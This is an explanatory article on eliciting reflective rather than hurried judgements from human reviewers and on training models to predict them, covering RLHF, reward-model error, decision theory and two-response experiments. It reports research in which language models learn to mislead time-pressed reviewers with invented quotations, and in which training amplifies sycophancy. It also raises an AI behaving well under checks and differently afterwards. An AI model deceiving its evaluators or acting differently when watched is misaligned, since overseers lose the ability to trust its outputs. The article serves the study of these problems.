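# Eliciting reflective judgements from human reviewers and training models to predict them

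## What reflective judgements are and why AI training needs them

A reflective judgement is the answer a reviewer gives after something has prompted them to think longer, give reasons, look things up or talk the matter over. A quick judgement is the answer the same reviewer gives at once, or under a short time limit, without such prompting. A reviewer is anyone who judges an item for someone else's use, such as a contractor comparing two AI answers, a fact-checker, a doctor reading a case or a referee of a research paper. Reviewers are also called raters, annotators or labellers in writing on AI. The difference matters because AI developers train and test their systems on very large numbers of human judgements, which reviewers usually make under time pressure.

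Suppose an AI model is asked a question about a story of nearly 4,000 words. It picks one of two possible answers and defends it in a paragraph with quotations from the text. The paragraph reads well, but the answer is wrong. One quotation does not appear in the story, and another comes from an irrelevant scene. A reviewer with three minutes cannot read the whole story, so she reads the paragraph, finds it coherent and approves the answer. With ten minutes and an instruction to find each quotation in the text, she would probably discover these problems and reject it.

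Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment very close to the hurried half of this example in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, three minutes to judge each of a small language model's answers about a long passage. Three to five readers without time limits had settled the right answers beforehand. The timed reviewers at first accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers. After training that rewarded human approval, the model was hardly any more accurate, but the reviewers accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The experiment compared hurried reviewers with other, unhurried readers, so it cannot show how much the same reviewers would have gained from more time. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program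 and could run it, but their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

### How judgements train a model

A label is a recorded human judgement that a developer uses to train or test a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard RLHF recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show reviewers different answers to the same prompt, record which one each reviewer prefers, and use these labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Next, the language model writes many new answers, most of which the reviewers never see. The reward model scores these answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

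The records contain little information. Lambert notes that reviewers often mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a choice of one answer over the other before training. A guess made in ten seconds then counts as much as a verdict reached after ten minutes of checking. The records are still expensive to collect, and Lambert puts the price of a small contract with a data company at about $500,000.

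The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and training adjusts them to best reproduce the recorded choices. Suppose A is correct, B is polished but wrong, and careful reviewers choose A 70% of the time. If reviewers also press the wrong button one time in five, the recorded share for A falls to 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin, and more labels only make the estimate of that 62% more precise. Suppose instead that hurried reviewers tend to prefer polished answers and choose A only 45% of the time. The reward model then scores B higher, and even a million more labels of the same kind won't change that, because they measure the hurried reviewers' preference more precisely, not the careful reviewers'.

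Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about reviewers who work under stress. Independent errors around a stable preference average out as the data grow, but a consistent bias in one direction remains, even when reviewers work independently. Shared working conditions can make the problem worse by correlating reviewers' errors, so that a thousand labels carry the information of far fewer. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not measure the effect. The same argument plausibly applies to haste, since a deadline affects everyone who works under it.

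There is better evidence on what each sort of error does once it is in the data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a reward model trained with 30% of the labels in a public dataset swapped at random still ordered more than 61% of answer pairs correctly, and it fell to chance only when 50% were swapped. However, the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved once about 16% of labels were wrong, or 33% for a larger model. Real errors are less evenly spread. Disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), so a dataset's average error rate can hide very poor labels on its hard items.

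For consistent error the clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assume unlimited data, which takes chance out of the picture. For each prompt they consider every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds with which people choose the agreeing one. If that average is above zero, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit people's choices, the reward model scores agreement higher on average. Training then adds to the problem. When it pushes only gently, the change in how often the model agrees is approximately

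β × Cov(g, r)

where g is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, r is the reward score and β is the strength of the push. A positive covariance means more agreement after training than before. Shapira and colleagues also checked public reward models, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and found that agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from ever larger batches made agreement more frequent; on the rest it made agreement rarer.

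None of this establishes that reviewers would favour agreeable answers less if they worked more slowly. A reviewer may favour such an answer because it seems kind or because she shares the user's mistake, and extra time may not remove either reason. Some faults of reward models also do not come from their labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, but favoured jargon and vague statements far more. In the experiment on long passages, the reward model behind the rise to 65.1% had learned from evaluators who worked without a time limit, so time alone may not be enough. The model may have imitated those evaluators badly, or their unhurried judgements may have had weaknesses of their own, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

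Human preferences are now one of several training signals. Developers reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, and they also use AI models to produce preference labels. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the move to AI feedback as a further reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting models reliably. Human judgement remains hardest to replace on tasks without clear criteria. One example, from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), is deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a model's behaviour outside the tests. They argue that human judgement on such tasks is systematically flawed, and that training for approval leaves a model's mistakes concentrated where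 reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Ways to bring about reflection

A reflection prompt is anything in a procedure that is meant to bring about reflection. The common ones are these:

- Delay: the reviewer has to wait before answering, or gets a longer time limit.
- Written reasons: the reviewer explains the answer, sometimes to a person who will read and question the explanation.
- A second answer: the reviewer answers once and then has the chance to answer again.
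- Considering the opposite: the reviewer looks for reasons why the first answer might be wrong.
- Access to information: the reviewer can consult a source text, search the web, run a program or put questions to an AI model.
- Discussion: reviewers exchange arguments and may revise their answers.

Delay, access to sources, discussion and written reasons are different treatments, and a result for one does not carry over to the rest. A delay supplies no new facts, and the reviewer may not spend it thinking about the question. Access to a source can let a reviewer correct an answer with very little extra thought. Discussion introduces another person's knowledge, along with that person's errors and some social pressure. The case for written reasons is mixed even in theory. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites research in which people drew on fewer of their own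 values when the situation demanded little deliberation or accountability, which suggests that having to explain oneself should help. It also cites a tradition in which quick intuition settles the answer and the reasons come afterwards. On that account, a reviewer who has to write reasons may just defend what she already thought.

The most direct way to test whether a prompt has any effect is a two-response design, in which each person answers a question quickly and then answers it again with time to think. Researchers then measure the change rate, the share of answers that differ between the quick and reflective conditions. They can also randomly assign different people to the two conditions. This prevents a person's first answer from influencing their second, but it shows only the difference between groups, not who changed their mind.

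### Three meanings of a better judgement

A change rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the answers improved or that a fifth got worse, depending on the standard used to judge them. Studies of reflection use at least three such standards.

One is closeness to the ground truth, the correct answer to a question where one exists independently of what reviewers say. For yes-or-no answers, researchers count errors. For probabilities, they often use the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the answer given and the correct one, where lower is better. A reviewer who puts a true claim at 60% has a squared error of 0.16, and moving to 80% cuts it to 0.04. Researchers can use the same measure to compare a model's predictions of a reviewer's answers with the answers the reviewer gives. Ground truth can itself depend on human judgement. In the experiment on long passages, it was the verdict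 of a few careful readers, so it partly reflected what people say when they have time.

Judgements can also be assessed by stability, which is whether the reviewer gives the same answer a week later, or by agreement, which is whether other reviewers give the same answer. The agreement rate is how often a judgement matches that of a reviewer who took no part in forming it. Reviewers who took part are excluded because people who have just talked each other into a view will naturally agree. Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls, as when a confident colleague talks a divided panel into a mistake.

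The last is endorsement, meaning that the person who made both judgements stands by the reflective one. On moral and political questions, this may be the only test that does not presuppose an answer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe its ideal form, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as the answer a person would give after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. No experiment can observe that answer, and ten extra minutes of thought bring a person only slightly closer to it. An experiment can ask a reviewer whether she stands by her second answer, but her reply is another judgement and may depend on how the question is asked. People's assessments of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences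 of irrational agents* (2017) uses this finding to argue against taking such assessments as final.

### The question in AI safety

Irving and Askell want AI systems to learn human values, which they roughly define as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. Asking people directly what they prefer will often fail to capture these values. Irving and Askell expected direct answers to come mainly from fast, heuristic thinking, but they wanted a combination of fast and slow thinking. They also named obstacles that more time would not remove, such as missing expertise and problems too large for one person to work through.

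Their preferred remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. They proposed experiments with people in every role, because the models of 2019 could not yet argue in ordinary language. They also suggested comparing the judges' decisions with those of, among others, people with more time to think. They thought it unclear whether the ideal, reflective equilibrium, is a well-defined concept for actual humans. Researchers at Oxford and the research organisation Ought worked on the related problem of predicting slow judgements with a model.

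The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since listed as an open problem whether giving reviewers more time to reflect helps or hurts training overall, since reviewers who label carefully produce fewer labels. It lists discussion between reviewers, weighting answers by confidence, letting reviewers question the model and giving them AI assistance as separate problems. The agenda assumes that a model's outputs have a true quality which people could know in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. This is the ground-truth standard, whereas Irving and Askell's definition rests on endorsement, so a reflection prompt could meet one standard and fail the other.

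A 2026 paper from the institute sets the problem in a wider frame. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgements enter at every stage of training, from the choice of data to audits and the oversight of finished systems. They name five bottlenecks in the supervision that people can give:

- People's judgements are biased and shift with the context.
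- People hold many different values and dispute them.
- Reviewers have only so much attention, which caps their throughput, the number of items they can judge.
- Counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened otherwise, goes only so far.
- Reviewers can verify only what their expertise covers.

Reflection helps with some of these problems more than others. It is most likely to help with biased judgement, and perhaps with weak counterfactual reasoning if the prompt makes reviewers imagine alternatives. Thinking for longer without new information is unlikely to help much when a reviewer lacks expertise. Reviewers may still disagree about contested values, and Irving and Askell expected disagreement to persist even at reflective equilibrium. Reflection also reduces throughput, because each judgement takes longer.

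That cost is the reason to train a model to predict reflective judgements, so that reviewers don't have to make them each time. Matching most of these judgements isn't enough. If only one answer in ten changes on reflection, a program that copies the quick answer matches the reflective one nine times out of ten but predicts none of the changes. Two questions need separate evidence: whether getting reviewers to think carefully first changes and improves their answers, and whether a model can learn to predict the careful answers.

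## Theory: what more thinking should do to an answer

Psychologists often describe a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of evidence. In their standard account, the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer keeps a running total that starts at zero. Evidence moves the total up towards the correct answer or down towards the wrong one, and she answers when it reaches an upper bound at +a or a lower bound at −a. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the evidence pushes the total upwards. Random noise also jolts the total in both directions, so she sometimes hits the wrong bound by accident. With one unit of noise, her chance of a correct answer is

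P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

and her average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as av grows. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, use the same two formulas in a different scaling.

A reflection prompt could change either quantity. A longer time limit or a request to be careful should raise a, the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before she decides. A source text or a search engine can change v by giving her different evidence. The table shows what happens when only a changes.

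| Bound a | Average decision time | Correct if v = 1 | Correct if v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 98% | 2% |

When v is 1, more thought helps, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the bound from 0.5 to 1 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. Doubling it again adds 10 points and takes more than twice as much extra time as the first doubling. When v is −1, the question is misleading, and more thought makes the answer worse because most of the evidence the reviewer collects points the wrong way. At a bound of 2, she is wrong 98% of the time. She takes exactly as long as she would when v is 1, so a slow answer is not evidence that she is right.

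*A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* treats the difficulty of a task as the gap between the probability of seeing evidence for the right answer and the probability of seeing evidence against it. If the second is larger, the drift is negative and the total tends towards the wrong answer. In the long-passage experiment, the wrong answer with invented quotations could plausibly have this effect on a reviewer who only rereads it, because she sees the same fluent prose each time. More rereading would not correct this, but if she looks up the quotations, the drift may become positive. At a bound of 1, a change in drift from −1 to 1 would raise her accuracy from 12% to 88%.

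Masís and colleagues produced something like a negative drift in rats. The animals had learned to lick a left or right port for water depending on which of two objects appeared on a screen. When a new pair of objects appeared, the rats guessed the port for each object from its resemblance to the old pair. The researchers chose the opposite rule, so accuracy started below 50%, and they counted the rats' signal as negative until accuracy rose above chance. Seven rats then had to answer more slowly than they usually did, and five had to answer faster. Both groups started with similar accuracy, but the slow group improved more quickly. However, every answer brought either water or a timeout, so the rats could find out that their first guess was wrong, unlike a reviewer who never hears whether her labels were right.

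### How long an item deserves

Time spent on one item is time taken from others. Researchers often assume that a decision-maker wants as many correct answers per unit of time as possible:

correct answers per unit of time = (1 − error rate) / (decision time + fixed time)

The fixed time is the time spent on everything except the decision, such as loading the next item. Each difficulty has one best bound, and *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* explains why that bound leads to short decisions on both very easy and very noisy items. Very easy items need little evidence for high accuracy, and on very noisy items even a long wait barely improves on a guess. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* reaches the same result, with a best bound that rises as items get harder and then falls to zero when the evidence is worthless.

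By the formula in the comparative study, the best decision time is about 4% of the fixed time for items so easy that the best policy errs 1% of the time. It peaks at about 19% when the error rate is near 18%, then falls to 9% at an error rate of 40% and 1% at 49%. With a minute of fixed time per item, the best decision time would be only about 11 seconds even for the items that warrant the most thought.

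Those figures are a poor guide for collecting labels, because the rule counts a wrong answer only as lost time, whereas a wrong label is also used to train a model. Guessing at the hardest items would maximise correct answers per hour but add random labels to the dataset. The result is still useful for showing that extra time helps most on items of middling difficulty. A project could leave out the hardest items or send them to an expert, for whom the drift may be higher.

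Reviewers also don't know in advance which items are hopeless. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* considers a mixture of easy and hard items in which a person has to infer each item's difficulty while collecting evidence. Depending on the mixture, the best bound may fall, rise or stay level over time. If it falls, the person settles for less evidence the longer an item takes, because the delay suggests that the item is hard.

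Another reason to go slowly is that it can speed up learning. At the start of a new task, when answers are close to guesses, the learning speed in the model of Masís and colleagues is proportional to decision time / (decision time + fixed time). Suppose the fixed time is four seconds per answer. Someone who guesses after one second gets about 6 correct answers a minute, and someone who waits four seconds gets 3.75 but learns two and a half times as fast. Rats in the experiment slowed down for new objects that they could learn to recognise. When the objects were invisible or nearly so, the rats slowed briefly and then answered faster than before. This suggests that slow practice with feedback might improve human reviewers' later quick judgements, but the experiment did not involve people.

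According to *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, people in laboratory tasks mostly answer more cautiously than they would if they followed the reward-maximising rule. If the same is true of professional data labellers, their haste probably comes more from deadlines and per-item pay than from temperament, and changing their working conditions could reduce it more than asking them to think harder.

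### Many quick labels or a few reflective ones

*Learning to maximize reward rate* describes the general problem as dividing a limited resource among outcomes when the quality of each depends on its share. For labels, the resource is reviewers' time. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem.

Suppose reviewers score an AI answer from 0 to 100, and there is a correct score. A quick label takes 1 minute. Quick labels are 5 points too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20. A reflective label takes 10 minutes, has no bias and has a standard deviation of 10. If reviewers' random errors are independent, the average of n labels has an expected squared error of

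bias² + (standard deviation)² / n

In B minutes of total work, reviewers can give an item B quick labels or B/10 reflective ones. The error is therefore 25 + 400/B for quick labels and 1000/B for reflective ones.

| Minutes for one item | Error with quick labels | Error with reflective labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 100 |
| 24 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 100 | 29 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 25.4 | 1 |

Reflective labels are more accurate than quick labels only when the total labelling time exceeds 24 minutes. If noise were the only source of error, quick labels would always be better, because reflection cuts the variance to a quarter but takes ten times as long. But quick labels also have a squared bias of 25, which collecting more of them doesn't reduce.

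The break-even budget depends a lot on the assumptions. If reflection reduces the bias only from 5 points to 3, the break-even budget rises from 24 minutes to 37.5. If a reflective label takes 3 minutes instead of 10, reflective labels are better at every budget. If reflection leaves the bias at 5 points, they are never better. On misleading items, reflection might increase the bias, as the accumulation model predicts when the drift is negative. If it raised the bias to 8 points, quick labels would be better at every budget.

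A reward model learns from all its items together, so the 24-minute threshold applies to the total time spent on items that share a bias. Few projects spend that long on a single item, but large datasets pass it almost immediately. If hurried reviewers overrate long answers by 5 points, the model learns the same mistake from a thousand one-minute labels on different long answers as it would from a thousand labels on one. If the bias instead varied haphazardly from item to item, it would behave more like noise, and the model could average much of it away. Whether slower labelling helps training overall, which AISI's agenda leaves open, therefore depends heavily on whether reflection removes errors that many items share.

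A project can also combine the two kinds of label. Suppose it collects quick labels on every item and both kinds on 100 of them, which takes 1,100 minutes for those 100. If the bias is the same for every item and the random errors are independent, the average gap between the two labels estimates the bias with a standard error of √(500/100), or about 2.2 points. With 1,000 such pairs, the standard error falls to 0.7. The project can then subtract this estimate from all its quick labels. A model that predicts reflective judgements does a more elaborate version of this, because it has to learn how the gap changes from one kind of item to another.

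### Christiano's considered judgement

The calculations so far need a correct answer against which to measure error. For questions without one, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Imagine that a person gets a question Q and a few days to answer it. She can calculate, run experiments and talk to friends. She can also put any other question to an oracle, J, which answers at once. Write R[J] for the answers she reaches with J to consult. The oracle gives her considered judgement if

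J = R[J]

In other words, J's answer to every question is the one she would reach after days of thought with J's help. Such a J is called a fixed point of R, because applying R to J returns J.

Chess shows why the definition is more powerful than a few days of ordinary thought. To find out whether White can win from some position, the person lists White's possible moves and asks J about the position after each one. If J is right about those positions, she will be right about this one. Her answers about those positions depend on positions another move later, and so on until checkmate, which she can recognise for herself. Her considered judgement can therefore be perfect about the whole game, even though she looks only one move ahead on each question.

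At least one fixed point always exists if J may answer at random. Suppose a contrary person always answers "yes" to some question when J says "no", and "no" when J says "yes". No definite answer can be a fixed point for her. But if J says "yes" half the time, she also says "yes" half the time, and the two match. The general case follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid shape, such as a disc, into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Christiano limits questions and answers to files of at most a gigabyte, so there are finitely many of each, and the possible oracles form such a shape. The map from J's probabilities to those of the person's answers is continuous because a small change in the former changes the latter only slightly.

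The theorem does not guarantee a unique fixed point. Suppose a person consults J three times on a yes-or-no question and goes with the majority. If J answers "yes" with probability p, her own answer is "yes" with probability 3p² − 2p³. This equals p when p is 0, ½ or 1, so "always no", "always yes" and a coin toss are all fixed points. If she starts from an oracle that answers "yes" 60% of the time and keeps replacing it with her own answers, the figure rises to 65%, then 72%, and eventually approaches 100%. If she starts from 40%, it falls towards zero. These two end points are opposite answers, and further reflection of this kind would change neither.

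The theorem also does not guarantee that a fixed point is good. If a chess player forgets that positions can repeat, their questions may form a circle in which each answer depends on the next, and almost any set of answers would be consistent. Christiano's extreme case is a virus-like answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are considering. He thought this unlikely, since people can answer some questions without help, and he hoped that very thorough checking would remove errors faster than it introduced them. He also suggested that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. He thought there was a good chance that adults are different, because they know to ask how they should approach a question, but he did not claim to have shown this.

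Christiano also described how to get such an oracle from a very good prediction algorithm. The algorithm keeps a log of earlier questions with the person's careful answers and uses it to predict her next answer. For 99% of questions, the program uses the prediction. For the other 1%, the person works out an answer over several days and can consult the predictor, and her answer is added to the log. If the predictions are perfect, they match what she would say after consulting them, which is the fixed-point condition.

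Christiano's first version trained the predictor on random questions, nearly all of them gibberish, so a predictor could get 99.999% of them right and still be wrong on every question that meant something. The second version draws the training questions from the predictor's own estimate of which questions will come up, so that training matches use. Similarly, reflective labels for a less powerful model should come from the same mix of items on which people will rely on its predictions. Christiano expected real, imperfect predictors to need many further ideas.

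### Uncovering a preference or constructing one

Christiano's definition leaves open what happens in the person's head during those days. She may be discovering a preference she already had or forming a new one. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described these positions in 1991 as the ends of a range. At one end, people have settled values on almost any subject, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, people have a few basic values and must work out on the spot what these imply for an unfamiliar question, so how the researcher asks helps shape the answer.

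The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic supplied some of the best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet when picking between the two, yet put a higher price on the riskier bet when valuing each separately. A single stored preference could not easily produce both answers. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

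On the first view, reflective and quick judgements measure the same thing, and the reflective ones have less error. Different reflection prompts should give increasingly similar answers as people think for longer. A developer could pool labels from people who wrote down reasons with labels from people who had a discussion. A model trained on the pool might come closer to a person's preference than her own reflective label does, because training averages out some of the random error in any single label.

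On the second view, what the model has to predict depends on how reviewers were prompted to reflect. A model trained on answers people gave after writing down their reasons may do badly at predicting what they say after a discussion. Pooling both kinds of answers could produce an average that neither procedure would yield. Developers would have to record how they collected each label and decide which procedure to imitate, a decision that more data could not settle.

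High predictive accuracy would not show which view is right, since a leading question can cause everyone to construct answers that are easy to predict. A better test would randomly assign people to different prompts and give every group ample time to think. If the groups' answers drew closer together, that would favour the first view, although people with similar upbringings might also construct similar preferences. A lasting gap would favour the second, unless one of the prompts had taught people something new or misled them. Which view is right probably varies with the item. A reviewer who checks whether a quotation is in a story discovers a fact, but one who decides how blunt an AI model should be with a grieving user may have no prior preference to discover.

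### Path dependence and inconsistency

If reflection can construct preferences, its result may depend on where it starts and which route it takes. A novel might turn most of its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist might learn that it would do the same to her. She would now call the change brainwashing, but after reading the book she would call it an insight. Her later endorsement can't show which description is right, because the book would also have changed the standard by which she judges. The order of experiences may matter too, so that someone who reads the novel and then volunteers at a hospice ends up with different values from someone who does the same things in reverse.

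The three obvious ways to choose one route as the right one all have problems. Giving the person all the facts would correct mistakes, such as her affection for a pet that is really a robot, but she could know every fact and still not know how to weigh loyalty against fairness. Letting her choose her own procedure works only if she has a settled view about procedures, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that she chose badly. Letting a wiser version of her choose is circular, since someone must first decide what would make her wiser. Requiring her to approve of the procedure afterwards is not enough either, because anything that changes a person thoroughly enough, including indoctrination, can meet that requirement.

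Defenders of reflection can reply that the routes may converge on many questions, and that where they don't, most may still rule out the same bad answers. A person can also proceed in small steps and approve each one before taking the next, which gives her some protection against reaching views she would now find appalling. This doesn't remove the problem, because many small steps can add up to a large change, and choosing each step still involves a value judgement.

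How much this objection matters depends on the task. Two reviewers who compare a quotation with its source should agree whatever they read first, and ten minutes of checking is unlikely to change anyone's values. The objection matters more when the labels concern moral or political questions and when the reflection prompt is long or persuasive. In those cases a developer could collect labels using several different prompts and trust the ones that match across prompts. Where the labels differ, a predictor could report the spread of answers instead of a single one.

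A broader objection is that people are too inconsistent for reflection to improve their judgements reliably. Their conclusions shift with the framing of an argument or the contents of a reading list, even in settings that seem neutral, and researchers have measured inconsistency among people who rate AI output. Some snap judgements may also be a valuable part of being human rather than mistakes to correct. On this view, developers should stop trying to make human judgements more accurate and instead look for an account of human values that holds up despite inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently capable AI could then predict what a committee would say about a proposal, and if the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. Relying on the prediction might even be safer, because people who meet in person can be manipulated.

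The obvious reply is that somebody has to check the prediction against judgements people have actually made, and repeat the check as their values change. An AI system might also behave well during such checks and differently afterwards. Supporters of reflection add that they meant to supplement introspection with experts from different cultures, negotiation, rewards for careful thought, and AI help in spotting biases and working out the consequences of a stated value.

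The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Both allow that predictions could replace many human judgements once people have tested them, and both need a standard for the test. The budget calculation suggests that inconsistency is tolerable when it is random variation from day to day, because that averages out. But if a reviewer's answers vary with the framing, an average over framings depends on which framings the researcher chose, so choosing the framings is also a way of choosing the standard.

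### Whether people would accept the results

People might agree on a way of reflecting even if they disagree about its results. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 workers in the United States on this possibility in *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*. The respondents disagreed sharply on moral questions. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years. Many also said they would keep their view even if a relevant fact, such as whether a fetus is conscious, turned out differently.

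The survey then presented seven ways to settle on a good social policy, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and choosing the policy that "comes from thinking really long about the issue". On average, respondents viewed all seven favourably, and democracy was the most popular. Approval generally rose when the questions described a future society of very intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. It fell when respondents had to imagine that the procedure had reached the opposite of their own view, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, average approval stayed positive for all but one of the seven, choosing a policy that one's friends and family agree with.

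Some of this approval may have come from optimism. Most respondents expected the procedures to produce results a little closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, although the correlations were all below 0.5. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, so Hobbhahn and colleagues ran a second survey with questions designed to draw out disagreement. The main results held under ordinary changes of wording but weakened when, for instance, the decision-makers had moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's. Approval was also much lower when a smart, benevolent AI made the decision instead of a smart, benevolent human.

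That last result matters for any plan to replace reflective judgements with predictions, because people who accept a procedure run by humans may not accept a model's forecast of its outcome. *Aligned with who* summarises a third survey, which asked 1,000 Americans in 2023 whose values should guide AI assistants, government advisers and robots that are smarter than humans. The researchers concluded that respondents might be open to AI systems that follow a procedure for arriving at better values. None of the three surveys had respondents go through such a procedure and then live with an answer they disliked.

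## Experiments on questions with a right answer

When a question has a known correct answer, an experimenter can see whether people change their minds after thinking and whether their new answers are better. Psychologists have mostly studied this with short puzzles that tempt people towards one wrong answer. For example, suppose a group consists of 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person picked from it at random is strong. Is this person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? Engineers outnumber boxers 199 to 1, so "engineer" is the better answer unless strength is more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers, but the word "strong" tempts people to answer "boxer".

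On the traditional account, nearly everyone automatically thinks of "boxer" first, and only some people then reason more slowly and correct themselves. If that is right, people who solve such a puzzle have usually corrected a wrong first answer, and a reviewer who has no time to reflect will usually answer incorrectly.

### The two-response design

To test this account, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without reflection. The two-response design gets at this in five steps:

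1. The participant sees a pattern of dots in a grid for about two seconds and tries to memorise it.
2. The problem appears, and she has a few seconds to choose an answer.
3. She picks the dot pattern out of several similar ones.
4. The same problem appears again, with no time limit and nothing to memorise.
5. She gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

The deadline leaves little time for reasoning, and remembering the dot pattern occupies the working memory that step-by-step reasoning needs. Many studies also ask for a confidence rating after each answer. Researchers usually discard trials on which the participant missed the deadline or picked the wrong pattern.

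In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four experiments of this kind with 419 adults. In the first, they only told people to answer at once. The second added a three-second deadline, the third used the dots without a deadline, and the fourth used both and had people remember the dots until after their final answer. They chose three seconds because another group had needed almost that long just to read the problems and click on something. Half the puzzles were base-rate problems like the one about the boxers. The others were syllogisms, such as "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", where the conclusion is true but does not follow.

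Each pair of answers fits one of four patterns. These are the counts from all four experiments together, for puzzles whose tempting answer was wrong:

| First answer, final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 449 | 624 |
| Wrong, right | 151 | 88 |
| Right, wrong | 48 | 53 |
| Wrong, wrong | 847 | 710 |
| Total | 1,495 | 1,475 |

The change rate counts both kinds of switch. For the base-rate problems it is

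(151 + 48) / 1,495 = 13.3%

The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that people put right:

151 / (151 + 847) = 15.1%

People also changed 48 of their 497 correct first answers, or 9.7%, to wrong ones. Overall, accuracy rose from 33% to 40%. On the syllogisms, people changed 9.6% of their first answers and corrected 11.0% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%, because more than a third of the changes were for the worse. Copying each person's first answer would therefore have predicted the final one 87% of the time on the base-rate problems and 90% of the time on the syllogisms.

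### Correct answers that needed no correction

Surprisingly, most correct final answers had also been correct the first time (top row of the table). This was true of 449 of the 600 correct final answers to base-rate problems (74.8%) and 87.6% of those to syllogisms. Neither the deadline nor the dots made this pattern rarer, so people probably hadn't stopped to think before giving their first answer. Bago and De Neys concluded that people can have a correct intuition alongside the tempting one, and that their answer depends on which is stronger.

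First answers were right more often when the tempting answer was correct, which would not happen if participants were only guessing between two options. Guessers would be right about half the time on every puzzle. On base-rate problems, about 93% of first answers were right when the tempting answer was correct, compared with 33% when it was wrong. The gap was smaller for syllogisms, at 77% against 46%. Participants were also fairly consistent. About 60% showed the same one of the four patterns on every base-rate problem, though only 35% did so on the syllogisms. Lucky guesses are therefore a more serious concern for the syllogisms, where first answers were not far from chance.

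If the same people tend to be right from the start, a project that needs correct labels may gain more from finding them than from giving everybody extra time. Confidence ratings would be less help in finding them, because people who gave the same answer twice were very confident in it whether it was right or wrong. People who changed their answer had been less sure at first. A project that sent only its reviewers' low-confidence answers back for a second look would probably catch many of the answers they were willing to change, but it would miss most of the errors.

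Later experiments have found correct first answers in tasks other than these puzzles. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* applied the design to two simple tests of attention. In the Stroop test, people see a colour word printed in a different colour and name the colour of the ink. In the Flanker test, they respond to a central symbol and ignore the ones around it. People often gave the correct answer even at the fast stage. A review, *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, disputes the common assumption that people can reach some correct answers only by thinking slowly. Researchers have since used the design on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer.

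Correct intuitions seem to take time to develop. In *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in which pupils relied heavily on slower thinking to solve logical puzzles, whereas able adults tend to have accurate first instincts. By analogy, reviewers who are new to a task might gain more from extra time than experienced reviewers, but none of these experiments followed reviewers as they learned a job.

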